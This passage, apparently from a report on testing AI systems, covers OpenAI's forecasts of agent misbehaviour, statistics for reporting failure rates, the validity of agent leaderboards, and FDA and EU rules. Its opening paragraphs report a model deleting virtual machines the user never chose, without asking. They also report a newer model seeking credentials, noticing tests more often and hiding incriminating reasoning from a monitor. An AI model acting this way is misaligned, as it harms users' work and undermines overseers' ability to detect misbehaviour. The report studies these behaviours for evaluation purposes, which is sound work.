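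OpenAI was able to partly check its forecast for coding agents. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe actions, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's staff used the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and started deleting work on them.

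In September, OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and ran Sol on the same tasks. The monitor flagged 34 severe actions by Astra and 73 by Sol, so Astra had 53% fewer. With so few cases, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70% (our calculation, which treats the two sets of flags as independent). Astra also had minor flags in fewer tasks (13.6%, compared with 19.5% for Sol), but it searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

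Two other findings make the fall harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The judge, by then GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook Astra's simulated ending for the real one in only 42.6% of cases, so the simulation still had recognisable flaws. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, although this filter may have missed tasks where a model suspected a test but didn't write that down.

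The monitor also relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. The monitor may therefore have raised fewer flags partly because it missed some misbehaviour. Checking the forecast against real use would not settle this if OpenAI used the same monitor. It would need evidence that doesn't depend on the reasoning, such as an inspection of what the agents changed.

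The safety and alignment sections of the Astra report contain no forecast for ChatGPT conversations and don't compare July's ChatGPT forecasts with how GPT-5.6 later behaved. For disallowed content, the report gives results on challenging prompts. Two documents from October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), do the same, and their model safety sections include no estimate from representative conversations. These results show whether a new model handles known hard cases better than the last one, but not how often it will produce disallowed content in ordinary use.

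## Reporting the results and judging someone else's report

Readers can understand OpenAI's two harassment rates for GPT-5.5, 17.8% and 0.056%, only if they know which conversations each rate covers. A company should therefore describe every collection it tests on. The table shows what the shop might publish about two protected collections, one drawn from all its conversations and one about battery fires.

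| Item | Representative sample | Stress collection |
|---|---|---|
| Population it stands for | Conversations with private customers in English and Polish | Messages about smoking or burning batteries |
| Source and dates | Website and app logs, 2–29 November 2026 | Five years of logs, plus messages that a fire officer wrote in October 2026 |
| Exclusions | Orders from businesses | Messages in other languages |
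| Selection method | 1,000 of 40,000 conversations, at random | 120 of 260 logged messages, at random, and all 180 written ones |
| Weights | None, since all conversations had an equal chance | None, but separate results for logged and written messages |
| Overlap with training | No shared customers | No shared customers or templates, but training includes other battery fires |
| Times scored | Once | Twice, because an earlier version failed |
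| Result and uncertainty | 51 failures, or 5.1% (95% interval 3.7% to 6.5%) | No failures; 95% upper limit of 2.5% for messages like the logged ones |

The entry on overlap should list what the shop checked, because "no overlap" may mean only that no item appears twice, without ruling out other levels of leakage. The number of scorings shows whether the winner's curse may have inflated the result. If a company leaves out either entry, a careful reader treats its result as a development score. A failure rate reported without the selection method describes only the cases tested.

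If a report omits the confidence interval, readers can calculate it from the score and the number of cases. An accuracy of 96% on 50 cases means two failures, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 1.1% to 13.5% for the failure rate.

The shop should also give the assistant's version, settings and tools, and say who graded the answers. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on ranking AI agents, cites an experiment in which organising an agent's steps differently raised its pass rate from 43.2% to 55.5%. It also cites a test where agreement was 0.61 for a language model grader and 0.74 to 0.82 among human experts, with 1 being perfect.

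Other companies can reuse the results if the failure rate is reported separately for each kind of task. Suppose a furniture shop is considering the same assistant, and its conversations are 30% order queries, 50% returns, 19% disputed charges and 1% danger reports. Using the first shop's failure rate for each kind, it can expect an overall rate of about 6.8% instead of 5.1%, provided its customers' requests are equally difficult.

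### Why the two results need separate tables

If an author pools representative and stress cases, the average depends on how many stress cases the author added. Suppose the shop tests both versions of its assistant on 1,000 random conversations, and the first fails on 51 and the second on 44. It then adds danger reports, on which the first fails 30% of the time and the second 45%, and publishes one average for each version.

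| Danger reports added | First version | Second version | Version that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.4% | Second |
| 20 | 5.6% | 5.2% | Second |
| 200 | 9.3% | 11.2% | First |
| 1,000 | 17.6% | 24.7% | First |

If *λ* is the share of stress cases in the pool, *R* the failure rate on the random cases and *S* the failure rate on the stress cases, the pooled rate is (1 − *λ*)*R* + *λS*. The two versions swap places at

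*λ* = (*R*₁ − *R*₂) / [(*R*₁ − *R*₂) + (*S*₂ − *S*₁)] = 0.7 / (0.7 + 15) = 4.5%

The shop reaches this share when it adds 47 danger reports. An author who prefers one version can make that version win by choosing how many danger reports to add.

Separate tables show that one difference is more certain than the other. The 0.7-point difference on the random conversations is well within chance variation, while the 15-point difference on 200 danger reports is about three standard errors. The second version is therefore almost certainly worse at danger reports, but may or may not be better overall.

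A company that needs a single number can weight failures by harm and publish the weights. If a mishandled danger report does 60 times as much harm as any other failure, the first version causes 22.8 units of harm per 100 conversations and the second causes 30.9. Readers who disagree with the factor of 60 can substitute their own, but the first version causes less harm at any factor above about six.

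### Claims that go too far

The next table pairs some common results with a claim that goes too far and one that the evidence supports.

| Result | Overreach | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant passed every battery-fire case | It is safe in use | It fails on at most 2.5% of messages like the logged ones, with 95% confidence. At one such message a week, that could still mean about one failure a year |
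| It fails on 0.1% of a representative sample | It is safe in an emergency | It rarely fails overall. If one use in 10,000 is an emergency, failing in all of them would add only 0.01 points to the rate |
| It fails on 20% of stress cases | One customer in five gets a bad answer | It can't handle some of these cases. The number of failures in use depends on how often such cases occur |
| It had no failures in 1,000 random conversations | It doesn't make mistakes | Its failure rate in that population is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence |
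| It failed on 5.1% of November's conversations | It will fail on 5.1% next year | This was roughly its rate with November's customers and products |
| The new version fails less often than the old one | The new version is safer | It makes fewer failures in total, but may make more serious ones |
| A red team found nothing | There is nothing to find | These attackers found nothing. How much that means depends on how often they find a known fault |
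| None of the test items were in the training data | It can handle new kinds of task | It can handle new examples of the kinds tested |

The shop's results illustrate the first row. Its assistant passed all 300 battery-fire cases but mishandled three of the ten danger reports in the representative sample, none of which involved a fire. In a related result, Rajput (2026) proves in *The Matching Principle* that a simple linear model can be stable under every input change the testers try and still react to one they didn't try.

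### Do agent rankings carry over to new conditions?

The system at the top of a public ranking may not be the best one for a buyer's own tasks. Patel and colleagues argue that rankings of AI agents by average score often don't hold under new conditions. They combine seven earlier papers on benchmarks and deployed systems with 14 studies that extend AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which agents help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers and pumps. They did not run new experiments.

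Their main evidence comes from a competition with 149 teams, which had a public leaderboard and a hidden final evaluation. They compare the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. If no systems are tied, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of systems and *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and reversed ones give −1. If five systems rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in public and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in the hidden test, *ρ* is 1 − 6 × 4/120 = 0.8.

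| Part of the competition | Teams compared | Correlation between public and hidden ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a task | 20 | 0.69 |
| Carrying it out | 13 | −0.13 |

In planning, the public ranking predicted the hidden ranking fairly well, although hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average. In execution, the public ranking appears not to have predicted the hidden one at all, but with only 13 teams the 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45. Patel and colleagues call this result only suggestive.

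Chance can also reorder systems even when conditions stay the same. The 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores, so many of them tied, and chance could have influenced how the tied teams ranked on the hidden test. The low correlations therefore don't show how much of the reordering came from new conditions.

The other evidence is mixed. Across six agent benchmarks, correlations between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. In one industrial test, the pass rate was 84.1% for problems with bearings and 42.7% for problems with motors. Rewriting requests in the vaguer style of real operators lowered the pass rate from 80.6% to 48.6%. These differences are large, but they would not change the ranking if they were the same for every agent.

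Patel and colleagues propose judging a ranking by its predictive validity, meaning how well it predicts the ranking under other conditions. They suggest three tests:

1. Rank the agents on a random part of the benchmark, then on the rest, keeping the same mixture of tasks in both. This is the mildest test, so passing it means little.
2. Rank them on all kinds of equipment except one, then on that one, and repeat this for every kind.
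3. Rank them again after rewording the requests, renaming the machines, changing how dates are expressed or adding irrelevant details.

The first test also provides a baseline for the other two, because any reordering in it comes from chance.

They also propose a score for each agent:

PV = *α* × (average score) − *β* × (spread of its ranks across the three tests) − *γ* × (spread of its scores across tasks)

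The spread of ranks is their standard deviation, and the spread of scores is their interquartile range. The formula has not yet been tested, nor have the weights *α*, *β* and *γ* been set. The plan is to choose weights that make the score predict ranks in the second and third tests as well as possible.

The formula has some odd properties. It penalises an agent that ranks unusually high in one test as much as one that ranks unusually low. If each task is scored pass or fail, the last term is 1 for an agent that passes 74% of tasks and 0 for one that passes 76%, so a tiny improvement could move an agent far up the ranking.

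To their credit, they set out four conditions in advance and promise to publish the position as refuted if these fail. One requires the correlation between old and new ranks to be below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests. Another requires an overlap below 0.85 between the top ten by the new score and the top ten by average score, where the overlap is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. This condition is easy to meet, because replacing a single agent lowers the overlap to 9/11, or 0.82.

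The evidence about industrial agents covers only one field, and none of it links rankings to results in real use, such as how often operators overrule an agent. The proposal is a reasonable research plan, not an established measure. For now, a buyer can use a public ranking to choose a few candidates and compare them on a representative sample of its own tasks.

### What regulators ask

In its draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, the FDA asks manufacturers for test data that are independent of the training and tuning data, generally come from different clinical sites, and represent the intended users and settings. A model can learn patterns specific to one hospital's scanners and staff, so testing at a different hospital guards against leakage through shared sources. The shop has only one site, so it separates its test data by customer and time period instead.

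The FDA also encourages manufacturers to collect evidence on whether a device benefits patients similarly across characteristics such as race, sex and age. They may need to sample small groups more heavily. If a group makes up 5% of a sample of 1,000 patients and the device fails on five of its 50 members, the 95% interval for that group's failure rate runs from about 4% to 21%.

The FDA has not finished this guidance, which it first gave second-tier priority for fiscal 2026 and later moved up. Taylor reports that the agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI during fiscal 2027. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before they are sold and monitor them afterwards. The 2025 guidance will still be a set of recommendations when it is final, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

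A test result applies to the version tested, which is a problem for a device whose model keeps changing. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lets a manufacturer submit its planned changes together with the methods for retraining and testing each new version. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The guidance is final, and the FDA updated it in August 2025.

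If a high-risk system learns from data, Article 10 of the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legally requires developers to build it on "training, validation and testing data sets that meet the quality criteria" in the same article. One criterion is that the data sets be representative for the system's intended purpose. For high-risk systems that don't learn from data, the criteria apply only to the testing data.

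The amendment also affects tests for discrimination. Comparing failure rates between ethnic groups requires knowing people's ethnicity, which EU law treats as specially protected data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to companies that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems.

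None of the rules for high-risk systems apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The shop's assistant probably belongs to neither group, since it only answers customers and is not part of a regulated product.

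The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until they finish the others, a company will have to make its own case that its test data are "sufficiently representative", using its records of the population, selection method and exclusions.
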